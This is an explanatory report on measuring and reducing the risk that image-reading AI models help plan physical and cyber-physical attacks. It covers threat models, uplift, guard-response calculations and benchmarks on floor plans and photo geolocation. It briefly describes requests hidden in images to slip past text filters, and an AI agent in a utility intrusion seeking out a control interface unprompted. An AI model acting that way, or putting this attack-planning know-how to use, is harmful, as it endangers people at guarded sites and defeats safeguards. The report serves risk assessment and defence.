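# Assessing and reducing the risk that multimodal AI models help plan physical and cyber-physical attacks

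## What vision-language models are and why they concern security planners

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and responds with text or actions. A tenant can photograph a boiler's control panel and ask what the amber light means. An office manager can upload a scanned floor plan and ask how far the meeting room is from the nearest exit. The best-known assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all accept images.

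A building's drawings give a burglar the same information they give an architect. Until recently, a stranger who got hold of them needed training, or help from someone trained, to understand much of them. Vision-language models concern security planners because they can now supply some of that skill, and anyone assessing the risk has to work out how much.

### How a picture becomes something a model can reason about

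A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers, and it writes by predicting one token after another. A photograph contains no such pieces, so engineers have to turn pixels into lists of numbers of the same kind. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, divides the machinery into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. Most current models still follow that plan, according to *BtsPruner* (2026), a paper on making them cheaper to run. A typical model handles a floor plan like this:

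1. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches, often 16 pixels by 16. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 64 × 64, or 4,096, of them.
2. It converts the colour values in each patch into a list of numbers, a vector.
3. A neural network adjusts every vector in light of all the others. A thin curved line means very little alone, but beside a break in a wall it is the symbol for a door. The vectors that come out of this step are the visual tokens.
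4. A smaller component, the projector, translates the visual tokens into the numerical format that the language model uses for words.
5. The language model receives the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence, and writes its answer token by token.

*LRCP* (2026), another paper on efficiency, gives the last step as a formula. Let V be the visual tokens, T the text of the request, and y₁, y₂, y₃ the successive tokens of the answer. Then:

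p(answer | V, T) = p(y₁ | V, T) × p(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, T, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor depends on both the picture and the words. The model uses the picture directly in its reasoning, without first having to produce a caption that another program could check. A filter that inspects only the user's words will miss whatever the picture contributes. Video works the same way, with a batch of visual tokens for each frame.

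Images take a lot of computation to process. Visual tokens often far outnumber text tokens, sometimes by a factor of 20, as *AdaptVision* (2025) reports, and higher resolution improves perception but adds even more tokens. Developers can reduce the computation by shrinking images or discarding tokens, but small print is easily lost. If an evaluator gives a model a shrunken plan and it misses half the doors, the result may reflect the shrinking more than the model's ability.

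The vision encoder holds only a small share of the model's parameters, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Vo attributes the model's knowledge of the world to its language model. That knowledge lets these models go beyond naming the objects in a picture and connect, for example, a valve symbol on a diagram with whatever the training text contained about valves.

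Models can still misread images. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is OpenAI's public account of its safety testing of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. Outside testers found that the model sometimes merged two labels that were close together, missed characters and symbols, and failed to recognise spatial locations and colour coding. Plant diagrams consist almost entirely of these elements. Models have improved a great deal since then, but these errors are still worth testing for.

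### What changes when the model has tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or a drone's controls. The model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. A surrounding program runs any tool commands the model outputs and feeds back the results as text or images. An agent surveying a roof might examine a frame from a drone's camera, find a cracked tile, send the drone closer, examine the next frame and write up the damage.

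An AI agent can work out which images it needs and what to look for in them, whereas a chatbot relies on its user to know both. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that such agents could complete complex and open-ended malicious instructions. The January 2026 intrusion at a Mexican water utility already hints at this. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), the AI singled out an industrial control interface without explicit instructions to look for one, though the attempts to log in failed.

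Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real agents should do better because they catch some of their errors and try again. Even so, a good score on single pictures is weak evidence that a model can complete a whole task.

### The vocabulary of risk

*Dual use* means that the same capability can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A ladder can reach a blocked gutter or an open bedroom window, and nobody can tell from the ladder which one its buyer has in mind. Requests to a model present the same difficulty. GAO says generative AI can be misused because it cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

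*Uplift* is a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model minus their chance without it. As a harmless example, suppose a beginner has a 60% chance of assembling a wardrobe correctly from the leaflet alone, and a 90% chance with a friend helping over the phone. The friend provides an uplift of 30 percentage points. A professional joiner who succeeds 99% of the time without help would gain almost nothing from the same call, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows who is being helped.

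*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what search engines, maps, books and skilled accomplices already make possible. It can grow when those alternatives become harder to use, just as a spare key under the doormat adds little to the risk of burglary until the back door is locked. Uplift concerns one person and one task, whereas marginal risk also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do.

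A model that only repeats public information can still add risk, because finding the pieces and fitting them together takes work. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes covert tests in which investigators posed as ordinary users of four popular AI platforms. The information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

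*Information technology* (IT), such as an office laptop that stores invoices, handles data. *Operational technology* (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and the office heating. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *operational technology* (2016) lists physical access control systems as an example, so the badge reader at the front door is also OT. Protecting a building and protecting a network overlap more than a company's separate departments might suggest.

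A *cyber-physical attack* uses computers to change or damage something physical. For example, someone who breaks into the account behind a family's smart thermostat and turns off the heating in January, so that the pipes burst, has carried out a cyber-physical attack. Copying the family's email address from the same account would only be data theft. On a larger scale, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported a coordinated attack that led some US utilities to issue boil-water notices and switch to manual operation.

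The thermostat intruder also had to know that unheated pipes freeze. This is a simple example of *process knowledge*, an understanding of how a physical system works and therefore of what changing its controls would do. Most householders know enough to ruin a house this way, but engineers at a water treatment works spend years learning how their plant works.

### Legitimate uses that safeguards have to preserve

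People with good reasons to ask about buildings and machinery ask many of the questions an intruder would.

| Use | Typical image | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Floor plan | Check door widths and corridor lengths against the brief |
| Building inspection | Photographs of a façade or roof | List visible cracks and corrosion |
| Evacuation planning | Floor plan with numbers of occupants | Find the longest walk to an exit and the likely bottlenecks |
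| Search and rescue | Drone footage of a flooded street | Locate people and a safe way to reach them |
| Help for blind users | Photograph from a phone | Describe where the door is and whether anyone is at the desk |
| Security consultancy | Site plan with camera positions | Find the areas that no camera covers |
| Plant maintenance | Piping diagram | Identify the valve that isolates a leaking pump |

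Several of these requests would look alarming without the first column. A consultant asks about gaps in camera coverage so they can close them, but a thief could ask the same question. A model that refused every such request would be unhelpful to consultants in order to hinder an occasional thief, who may have other ways to find the gaps.

Help for blind users is the best documented case. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people, began a pilot of GPT-4V with nearly 200 testers in March 2023. OpenAI reported that by September, 16,000 people were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI designed the product to describe faces without naming anyone. Such a description is an early example of a *safe completion*, a response that gives as much help as is safe and withholds the rest.

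Infrastructure operators also use AI. In guidelines issued in April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) named physical security, including surveillance systems, as one of ten categories of beneficial AI use. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) reports that the federal agencies responsible for the various sectors had together identified more than 150 beneficial uses. A crude safeguard could therefore prevent security staff from using a helpful tool.

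### Where the concern came from

OpenAI's 2023 system card treated finding locations and identifying people from images as privacy risks. When asked for a location, the model usually got no further than naming the city, and OpenAI thought this made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise whereabouts with the model alone. That result covers one model from 2023 and can't be assumed to hold for current models without new tests. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to identify people, and measured a refusal rate above 98%. Requests like these were ordinary, since a fifth of the prompts that OpenAI sampled from early users sought a general description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?"

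OpenAI also recognised that harmless words and a harmless picture can combine into a harmful request. To train against this, it replaced some of the words in harmful text requests with pictures, such as a photograph of a knife in place of a verb. The method is a way to check whether pictures can bypass safeguards built for text. But anyone could restate those requests entirely in words without losing any meaning. An *image-dependent harm* is harder to catch, because fulfilling the request requires reasoning about what the image shows, such as the layout of a particular building.

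OpenAI's account of the outside testing focused on six areas, which did not include physical security or weapons development. OpenAI said it did not focus on weapons development because image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" there. That assumption was perhaps fair for a model that had trouble recognising where things were in a picture, but it is much harder to defend for a model that reads building plans well.

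The US government came to the subject from the side of infrastructure. An executive order of October 2023 gave the agencies responsible for each sector 90 days to assess the risks of AI. In December 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, offered them a preliminary set of three categories, which GAO sets out as follows:

- attacks using AI, where someone uses it to automate, enhance, plan or scale a physical or cyber attack;
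- attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure, for instance by manipulating them into harmful behaviour;
- failures in the design or implementation of AI, with no attacker necessary.

DHS then organised its April 2024 guidelines around three categories of risk, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The first category includes using AI to plan attacks, so it covers someone who prepares an attack with a floor plan and a chatbot.

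The agencies found it easier to categorize risks than to measure them. GAO found that none of the 17 assessments they submitted measured both how likely a harm was and how severe it would be, yet 16 listed ways to reduce the risk. The agencies cited the 90-day deadline, and the official template did not include likelihood.

### Why doctored images are a separate problem

Wearing a printed pattern so that a security camera's software fails to detect a person is an attack on an AI system, the second of the DHS categories. The harm comes from the model's mistake, so a more accurate model would reduce it. In misuse, by contrast, the model works as its developer intended and gives the user a correct answer, and greater accuracy makes that answer more useful to an attacker. The concern here is only misuse of a working model, not doctored images or design failures, such as a plant's own monitoring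 system misreading a gauge.

A user may write a forbidden request in an image, hoping that a filter for typed words will miss it. This kind of altered image counts as misuse because the user still wants a correct answer from a working model. In 2023, OpenAI responded by extracting the text from uploaded images and running it through its moderation system along with the user's typed text.

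## Working out which steps of an attack a model could make easier

How much a correct answer helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker lacks. If someone can't read a floor plan and is also too afraid to break in, a model that explains the plan brings them hardly any closer to a burglary. So an assessor starts by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what steps they would have to take to get it. The assessor then works out which of those steps a vision-language model could make easier.

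### Who might attack, and what they lack

Security engineers worked this way long before AI. In *Overview of Emerging Threats to the United States*, Garcia (1997) advised designers to define a threat by its motivation, numbers, capabilities, tactics and goals before designing any protection. Garcia worked at Sandia National Laboratories, the US research centre that developed much of the field's method. A site can face several threats at once. In Garcia's example, a manufacturer may have more to fear from staff who take products or information than from outsiders who steal computers or cars.

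A first draft for AI misuse might look like this. The entries are assumptions, which an assessor should replace with evidence about the site.

| Actor | Usual aim | Usually has | Usually lacks | What a model that reads images might add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individual | Revenge, attention or quick money | A motive | Patience and a plan | A plan before the impulse passes |
| Organised criminals | Money | People, equipment and experience | Time to study many sites | Faster comparison of targets |
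| Insider | Money or revenge | Access and local knowledge | Understanding of systems outside their own job | Explanations of unfamiliar diagrams |
| State | Spying or disruption | Specialists and funds | Enough specialists for every task | Saved labour |

The risk from impulsive people is easy to underestimate. The tedium of planning helps prevent their attacks, because many will calm down or give up before they finish. The time that AI platforms saved in GAO's covert tests may matter little to a patient gang but a great deal to someone who would lose the urge to attack within days.

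*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of AI on nine kinds of cyber attack, using a scale of attackers that runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions (OC5). In its models, AI did not consistently help one end of the scale more than the other. An assessor should therefore check each actor separately rather than assume that novices always gain the most.

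### Steps that depend on information

A step is information-limited if a person fails at it mainly because they don't know something. It is action-limited if they could know everything relevant and still fail because they lack access, materials, nerve or practice. A rough test is to imagine that the person can phone a well-informed friend who will answer any question. If the answers would get them through the step, it is information-limited.

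| Stage | What usually holds people up | Where a model that reads images could help |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Information | Comparing photographs and maps of many sites |
| Learning about the site | Information, plus whatever only a visit would reveal | Explaining plans, signs and diagrams |
| Making a plan | Information and judgement | Fitting the pieces together |
| Finding people and equipment | Money, contacts and legal controls | Little |
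| Practising | Time, skill and a suitable place | Some coaching |
| Carrying out the attack | Access, nerve and physical skill | Little, unless it can advise as events unfold |
| Getting away | Nerve, luck and the speed of the police | Some help with planning |

Models help mostly with the steps in the first three rows, but this boundary can shift. An agent that controls a drone can do part of a site visit that once required a person to be there. In an attack on an industrial plant, the missing information may be how the plant's process works, which takes far longer to learn than the layout of a building.

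"Information" is still a coarse label. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider how much time, effort and knowledge each stage of an attack requires, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They then identify bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest, and test models on those. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), the DeepMind team counted any step that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck. Focusing on bottlenecks helps evaluators avoid the common mistake of carefully measuring how well a model does something that attackers never found difficult.

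How much a model's help with planning raises the chance of a successful attack depends on the later stages, even when the model has no effect on them. Suppose a novice makes a workable plan half the time, and everything after the plan goes right 10% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A model that guaranteed a workable plan would raise that to 10%, an uplift of five percentage points. For a group that plans just as badly but gets everything else right 80% of the time, the same help would raise the chance from 40% to 80%, an uplift of 40 points.

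A group that competent probably plans well already, so it has less to gain from an AI model's help. The more worrying actor has the means and lacks only the knowledge. A threat model that lists actors by skill alone will tend to miss this person, who might be a tradesman with the right tools and a grudge.

### Better attackers and more attacks

A model can improve an attacker's skills or let the same attacker do more. Rodriguez and colleagues call the first *capability uplift*, which allows more people to mount sophisticated attacks. *Throughput uplift* is an increase in the scale and speed of attacks. For example, a burglar gains capability if a model helps them understand a floor plan they could not have read alone. If a gang can already read floor plans, a model that helps it go through 300 in an evening to find the five most promising buildings increases its throughput.

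Capability uplift and throughput uplift require different tests. An evaluator can detect capability uplift by having novices attempt a task with and without the model. To detect throughput uplift, the evaluator has to measure how long the work takes or how many cases a person completes in a day.

Throughput probably matters less for physical attacks than for purely digital ones. Software can send the same malicious email to a million people, but a burglar still has to visit each building. A model would mostly help the burglar choose targets, and a faster search could lead to more harmful burglaries even if their number doesn't rise.

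When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it solved 12 of their 50 cyber challenges and none of the hard ones. They concluded that AI was then helping attackers work faster and at larger scale, but bringing little disruptive change in what they could do. This distinction is still useful, but the model is now several generations old, so anyone assessing a current one needs to measure both kinds of uplift again.

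Murray and colleagues offer a way to put them into one sum. They model risk as four factors multiplied together:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

In an invented region, 200 people each try to rob a warehouse once every two years. They succeed 5% of the time and take $40,000 when they do. The expected loss is 200 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $40,000, or $200,000 a year. If a model doubled the success rate, the loss would rise to $400,000. If it also led another 40 people to attempt robberies at the same rate, the loss would be $480,000. An uplift trial with volunteers could detect the doubled success rate but not the increase in the number of people attempting robberies.

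These inputs are hard to estimate. For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate the factors for one scenario, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across them. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The models are useful because they let two people who disagree about the total find out which factor they disagree about.

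### Comparing the model with what people already have

All of these sums need a starting point. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for marginal risk with six steps. They wrote it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, but it works for other models too. Here it is for an invented case in which burglars use an assistant to read office floor plans from letting advertisements:

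1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources. Here the actors are local burglars with basic tools and no training in reading plans.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Find out how often burglars break into such offices already, and whether they bother with plans.
3. **List the existing defences.** These include locks, alarms, guards and the criminal law.
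4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Compare burglars who have the plan and the model with burglars who have the plan and a search engine.
5. **Consider how easily defenders could respond.** Letting agents might publish simpler plans, for instance, and building managers could use the same model to find weak points first.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** One might be that models will keep getting better at reading small print.

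People often go wrong at the fourth step by not comparing the model with what attackers could do without it. Showing that a model can explain a floor plan is evidence of capability, but it is evidence of marginal risk only if the burglars would not have understood the plan without the model, and if understanding it changes what they can do.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that the incomplete studies aren't necessarily wrong, but are insufficient on their own to show an increase in risk. Using the same framework, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers had long used other tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, since open models let non-experts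 do what had once taken skill with Photoshop. Both judgments date from early 2024 and would need fresh evidence today.

Lack of information may also be the wrong obstacle to study. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies of biological weapons in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. They add that information might not be a major barrier to such attacks. The studies concern old models and a different kind of weapon, but the same doubt applies to burglary, since a burglar can understand the plan and still be unable to get through the door.

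The framework's designers acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it can't be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. They also acknowledge that it covers only risks somebody has already thought of.

If each new model is compared only with the one before, every release can look harmless while the total increase in risk grows. Five releases that each add three percentage points to a novice's chance of success add 15 points in total. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using a baseline with little or no AI. That comparison shows the cumulative change, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what that release would change, so an assessment should report both figures.

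### What a minute is worth at a guarded site

So far, "probability of success" has been a single number. For a guarded building, engineers have a standard way to calculate it from the defender's side. Sandia developed the method in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after Congress called for better security for nuclear materials, and it reached a wider readership through Garcia (2007), in *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a set of course notes, gives the equation:

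effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that guards arrive in adequate numbers before the intruder has finished. Neutralisation means that, having arrived, they stop the intruder, who may surrender, run away or fight and lose. An alarm counts towards interruption only if it comes early enough. The last point on the intruder's route where the guards' response time is shorter than the time the intruder still needs is the *critical detection point*. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one alarm goes off at or before it:

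probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Each P is the chance of detection at one point, and the product leaves out any point that comes too late.

Suppose an archive has two detection points. The first detects an intruder with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.8. Guards take 5 minutes to respond. An intruder who doesn't know the building still needs 9 minutes after passing the first point and 5.5 minutes after the second, so an alarm at either point gives the guards enough time. Both points miss the intruder with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the guards interrupt the intruder with probability 0.90. If they stop 80% of the intruders they reach, the security system's effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72.

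Now suppose the intruder has studied the layout with a model's help and spends one minute less finding the way after the second point. Only 4.5 minutes remain when the second alarm sounds, so the guards arrive half a minute late and that alarm no longer counts. Interruption falls to 0.50 and effectiveness to 0.40.

| Case | Time left after second point | Guards' response | Interruption | Effectiveness |
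|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder doesn't know the layout | 5.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Intruder knows the layout | 4.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Same intruder, faster guards | 4.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.90 | 0.72 |

If the guards can respond in 4 minutes, the second alarm comes in time again and the site regains all the protection it lost. The defender doesn't need to keep the layout secret or control what any AI model will explain.

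The damage depends on the site's margin. Had the intruder needed 8 minutes after the second point, saving one of them would have made no difference. If an uplift study finds that a model saved users a minute, researchers therefore need to compare that minute with real response times to judge how much danger it creates. *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of Sandia slides (Aragon, 2013), shows that guards can arrive too late because detection comes late, barriers cause too little delay, or the response is slow. Better knowledge of a layout mostly reduces delay, but the defender can make up the loss by improving any of the three.

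The drop from 0.72 to 0.40 is so large partly because the calculation treats times as exact. Sandia has a version that lets them vary. If the guards' response time and the intruder's remaining time each vary around the averages above with a standard deviation of one minute, the probability of interruption falls from about 0.75 to 0.64, and effectiveness falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The lost minute then lowers effectiveness by about 9 percentage points instead of 32. Anyone who reports a large drop from a small saving in time should say which version they used.

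Sandia's conservative measure scores a whole site by its weakest path, on the assumption that the intruder will take it. A site that was planned around a well-informed intruder should therefore lose little protection when AI models make more intruders well informed. The archive was vulnerable because its 5.5 minutes depended on the intruder getting lost. Sites that rely on obscurity in this way, perhaps without their planners noticing, have the most to lose as models get better at reading plans.

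At the other extreme, some sites can't delay an attacker long enough for guards to arrive. Garcia told Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that if the police take 20 minutes, a site needs more than 20 minutes of delay. Few corner shops can manage that, so their probability of interruption is close to zero with or without AI. Garcia advised taking the cash out of the register overnight.

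Real evaluations use much more detail than the archive example. Sandia's course notes multiply a path's interruption figure by a crude estimate of neutralisation. They describe this method as "now-discredited" but keep it because it is practical to teach. Working analysts develop a full scenario and test it with tabletop exercises, computer simulations or mock attacks. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, issued by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2025, still uses the probabilities of interruption and neutralisation, but also recommends scenario analysis, which can estimate effectiveness directly.

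### What the equation leaves out

Effectiveness is the chance of stopping an attack that has already begun, so it doesn't include deterrence, which affects how many attacks begin. Garcia argued for leaving deterrence out because it depends on the attacker's state of mind, and because an attacker scared off by a camera may attack somewhere nearby instead. That makes sense when designing one building, but when judging an AI model used by millions of people, the number of attempts is too important to ignore. A site with an effectiveness of 0.72 can expect 2.8 successful attacks from every 10 attempts. If easier planning led to 20 attempts, it could expect 5.6 successful attacks, even though its effectiveness would still be 0.72.

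The equation also leaves out the size of the loss. Stealing a laptop and contaminating a reservoir could have the same probability of success, so that probability has to go back into a sum like that of Murray and colleagues, which includes both attempts and harm.

Insiders are also hard to fit into this analysis. Sandia National Laboratories treats them as a formidable threat because their knowledge, access and authority may let them bypass parts of the security system. It analyses insiders separately when they act alone, and considers their effect on detection, delay and response when they help an outsider. A model that reads floor plans would be of little use to an employee who already knows the building. But it could give an outsider some of the layout knowledge that once required an insider's help, so the outsider would have to trust fewer people. Analysts who count the need for an accomplice's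 knowledge as a barrier should check whether a model could now supply that knowledge.

Finally, the calculation treats its parts as independent. Williams, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience-Based Performance Measures for Next-Generation Systems Security Engineering*, criticise this assumption and argue that the traditional method works poorly against cyber attacks, inventive adversaries and malicious AI. Suppose a single fault in the archive's alarm network silences both detection points 10% of the time. The probability of interruption then falls from 0.90 to 0.81, even though each detector passes its own test. A cyber attacker could cause such a fault deliberately. IAEA guidance therefore recommends evaluating the security system's computer network separately, then repeating the physical scenarios assuming an attacker has compromised the network.

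## Testing what models can read from floor plans, photographs and maps

The intruder in the archive example saved a minute because a model explained the building's layout correctly. If the model had put the stairs at the wrong end of the corridor, the intruder would have lost time. An assessor therefore needs to know how accurately models read images. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

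A model's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Comparing the model with architects shows whether it could replace a hired expert, while comparing it with untrained people comes closer to measuring uplift, because it shows whether the model has a skill that a novice lacks.

### Architectural and engineering drawings

Counting the doors on a plan sounds like the easiest possible test, yet general-purpose models have been bad at it. Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *AECV-Bench*, gave ten models from late 2025 a set of 120 floor plans and asked how many doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets each one showed. Gemini 3 Pro did best:

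| Item | Plans with exactly the right count | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 39% | 15% |
| Windows | 34% | 20% |
| Bedrooms | 89% | 5% |
| Toilets | 82% | 12% |

Floor plans often label bedrooms and toilets, so a model can find them by reading, but doors and windows usually appear only as symbols, which vary between drawing styles. Models showed the same weakness in a second test, with 192 questions about 21 drawings. The best models read text with up to 95% accuracy but scored only 60% to just under 80% on spatial questions, such as which rooms adjoin, and did worst at counting.

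The door scores may understate how well models read floor plans. Under the benchmark's rules, a double door counts as two, a sliding glass door counts as a window and a sliding closet door doesn't count at all. People would make mistakes with these rules too, though there is no human score to show how often. With an error of 15%, a model would count 17 or 23 doors on a plan that has 20, which is too inaccurate for ordering doors but wouldn't stop anyone from finding the main staircase.

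Untrained people also struggle with drawings. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) has 354 multiple-choice questions about recognising the same building in different kinds of picture. One type shows a floor plan and asks which of four photographs comes from that building. Guessing would score 25%. Non-experts recruited online scored 35%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 25 models, scored 84%.

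This is strong evidence that a model can supply a skill most novices lack, although the online recruits may not have tried very hard. The questions were also deliberately difficult, since the set includes only those that at least two of four older models had failed. However, the models were worse at matching plans to photographs than at matching photographs to each other, and plans matter most here.

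A building's owner may keep the plans private but still publish photographs of the rooms. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can draw a flat's floor plan from about 20 interior photographs. The score depends on whether the model connects the right rooms and ranks them correctly by size.

Models recover a building's general shape more reliably than its exact dimensions. In *When Should a Network Emit Geometry, and When Should It Detect It?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro converted pictures of 200 floor plans into coordinates. It scored 0.81 out of 1 with a generous margin of error and 0.47 with a margin about three times tighter.

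*MURIS* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan routes through furnished homes. Each model received an overhead picture with a start and an end point, and had to plan a path that touched no wall or furniture. In simulated homes, seven proprietary models succeeded 27% to 34% of the time. The test is strict because a single contact fails the whole route. A robot needs that precision, but a person can walk round a sofa and mostly needs to know which room comes next.

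Yu and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model on about 187,000 examples of map reading. One task was to work out from several eye-level pictures where on the map the camera stood and which way it faced. Under the stricter scoring, which allowed an error of about 20 centimetres and 15 degrees, no general-purpose model succeeded more than 0.2% of the time. The retrained model succeeded 62% of the time, though only 40% on routes. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version may badly understate what a determined user could get from it.

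Understanding a drawing can also require engineering knowledge. *MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,212 questions about figures in architecture and engineering papers, each of which requires the reader to apply a principle to what the figure shows. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models at 52%, while qualified architects and engineers scored 95%. In more than a third of the failures, the model found the evidence and the principle but didn't combine them correctly. The gap is partly due to how the questions were selected, because Du and colleagues removed any that a test model could answer in five or more of eight attempts. Still, it suggests that a model that scores well on reading plans may not understand what they imply.

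Most of these tests show the model one or a few drawings and give it no tools. A real building may have hundreds of sheets that refer to one another. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on draw sets of this kind and found tools and agent design techniques that improved results for every underlying model tested. An evaluator who tests a model without these additions should therefore treat its score as a minimum estimate of what it can do.

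### Where a photograph was taken

Identifying where a photograph was taken could lead a stalker from a selfie to the victim's neighbourhood, but it adds nothing for an attacker who already knows where the target is. In 2023, OpenAI was somewhat reassured that its model could usually identify only the city, but newer models often identify locations much more precisely.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested how well AI models can work out where a photograph was taken. Their benchmark, DoxBench, consists of 500 photographs they took in California, including selfies and pictures of homes. For comparison, they recruited 268 people who could search the internet but had little practice at the task. California's privacy law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,850 feet (564 metres). The recruits located 6% of the photographs that precisely, GPT-5 17%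 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 20%.

California is only one place, and a model may know it unusually well. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world and removed any with famous landmarks or other direct giveaways. With a structured procedure to follow, Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of them within a kilometre and 58% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents each. Broad features such as climate and terrain mostly helped it find the region. Small local details helped it find the street, so evaluators should test photographs, like plans, at full resolution.

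Experts are still better than the models at the game GeoGuessr, in which players work out where they are from Google Street View. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, let 23 models turn, zoom and move through Street View scenes, including 42 rounds from the finals of the game's world championship. The benchmark awards points by distance:

points = 5,000 × e^(−d / 1,492)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the right answer. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and a guess 1,492 kilometres away earns about 1,840. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 4,352 points, equivalent to a miss of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to a miss of 70 kilometres.

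The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the finalists had only a minute per round and the models had to state coordinates instead of placing their guess on a map. Claude Opus 4.8 did better when it couldn't move at all. It scored 4,646 points in that version, which corresponds to a guess about 110 kilometres off, so one panorama was enough for a good guess.

Guessing a location to within 100 kilometres is an impressive game score but gives little help in finding a particular house. In a separate set of questions, the five strongest models named the right country 81% to 89% of the time and the right street 27% to 45% of the time. The street figures are rough because only 11 questions asked for a street. The models did even worse at finding, reading or counting objects that were out of sight at the start, and none scored above 35% on those tasks.

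Many scores in location tests are low because the model didn't answer. Across all 23 models, 46% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or replied that it didn't know. On another set of locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the ones it answered. In Luo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of the photographs, but was within about 400 metres on half of those.

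These models may have answered only the easy cases, so the higher figures probably overstate their ability. The lower ones understate it, because a user might get a model to guess after it declines to answer. A report on location-finding should give the share of photographs the model answered, its accuracy on those, and its overall score. A model's ability to find the place is a separate question from whether it should refuse.

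### Maps and satellite images

A question about a map sometimes needs no map reading at all. If the answer is a street name printed in large letters, a model can find it by reading text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMapBench*, devised a way to check for this. They had GPT-4.1 describe each image without knowing the question, then answer from the description alone. The visual dependency index is the share of accuracy the model loses:

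visual dependency = (accuracy with the image − accuracy with the description) / accuracy with the image

When GPT-4.1 was given text descriptions of up to 1,024 tokens instead of the images, it lost 34% of its accuracy on a set of map questions but only 8% on a well-known benchmark of scanned documents. An evaluator can run the same check on new floor-plan questions. If the loss is close to zero, the questions mostly test how well the model reads labels.

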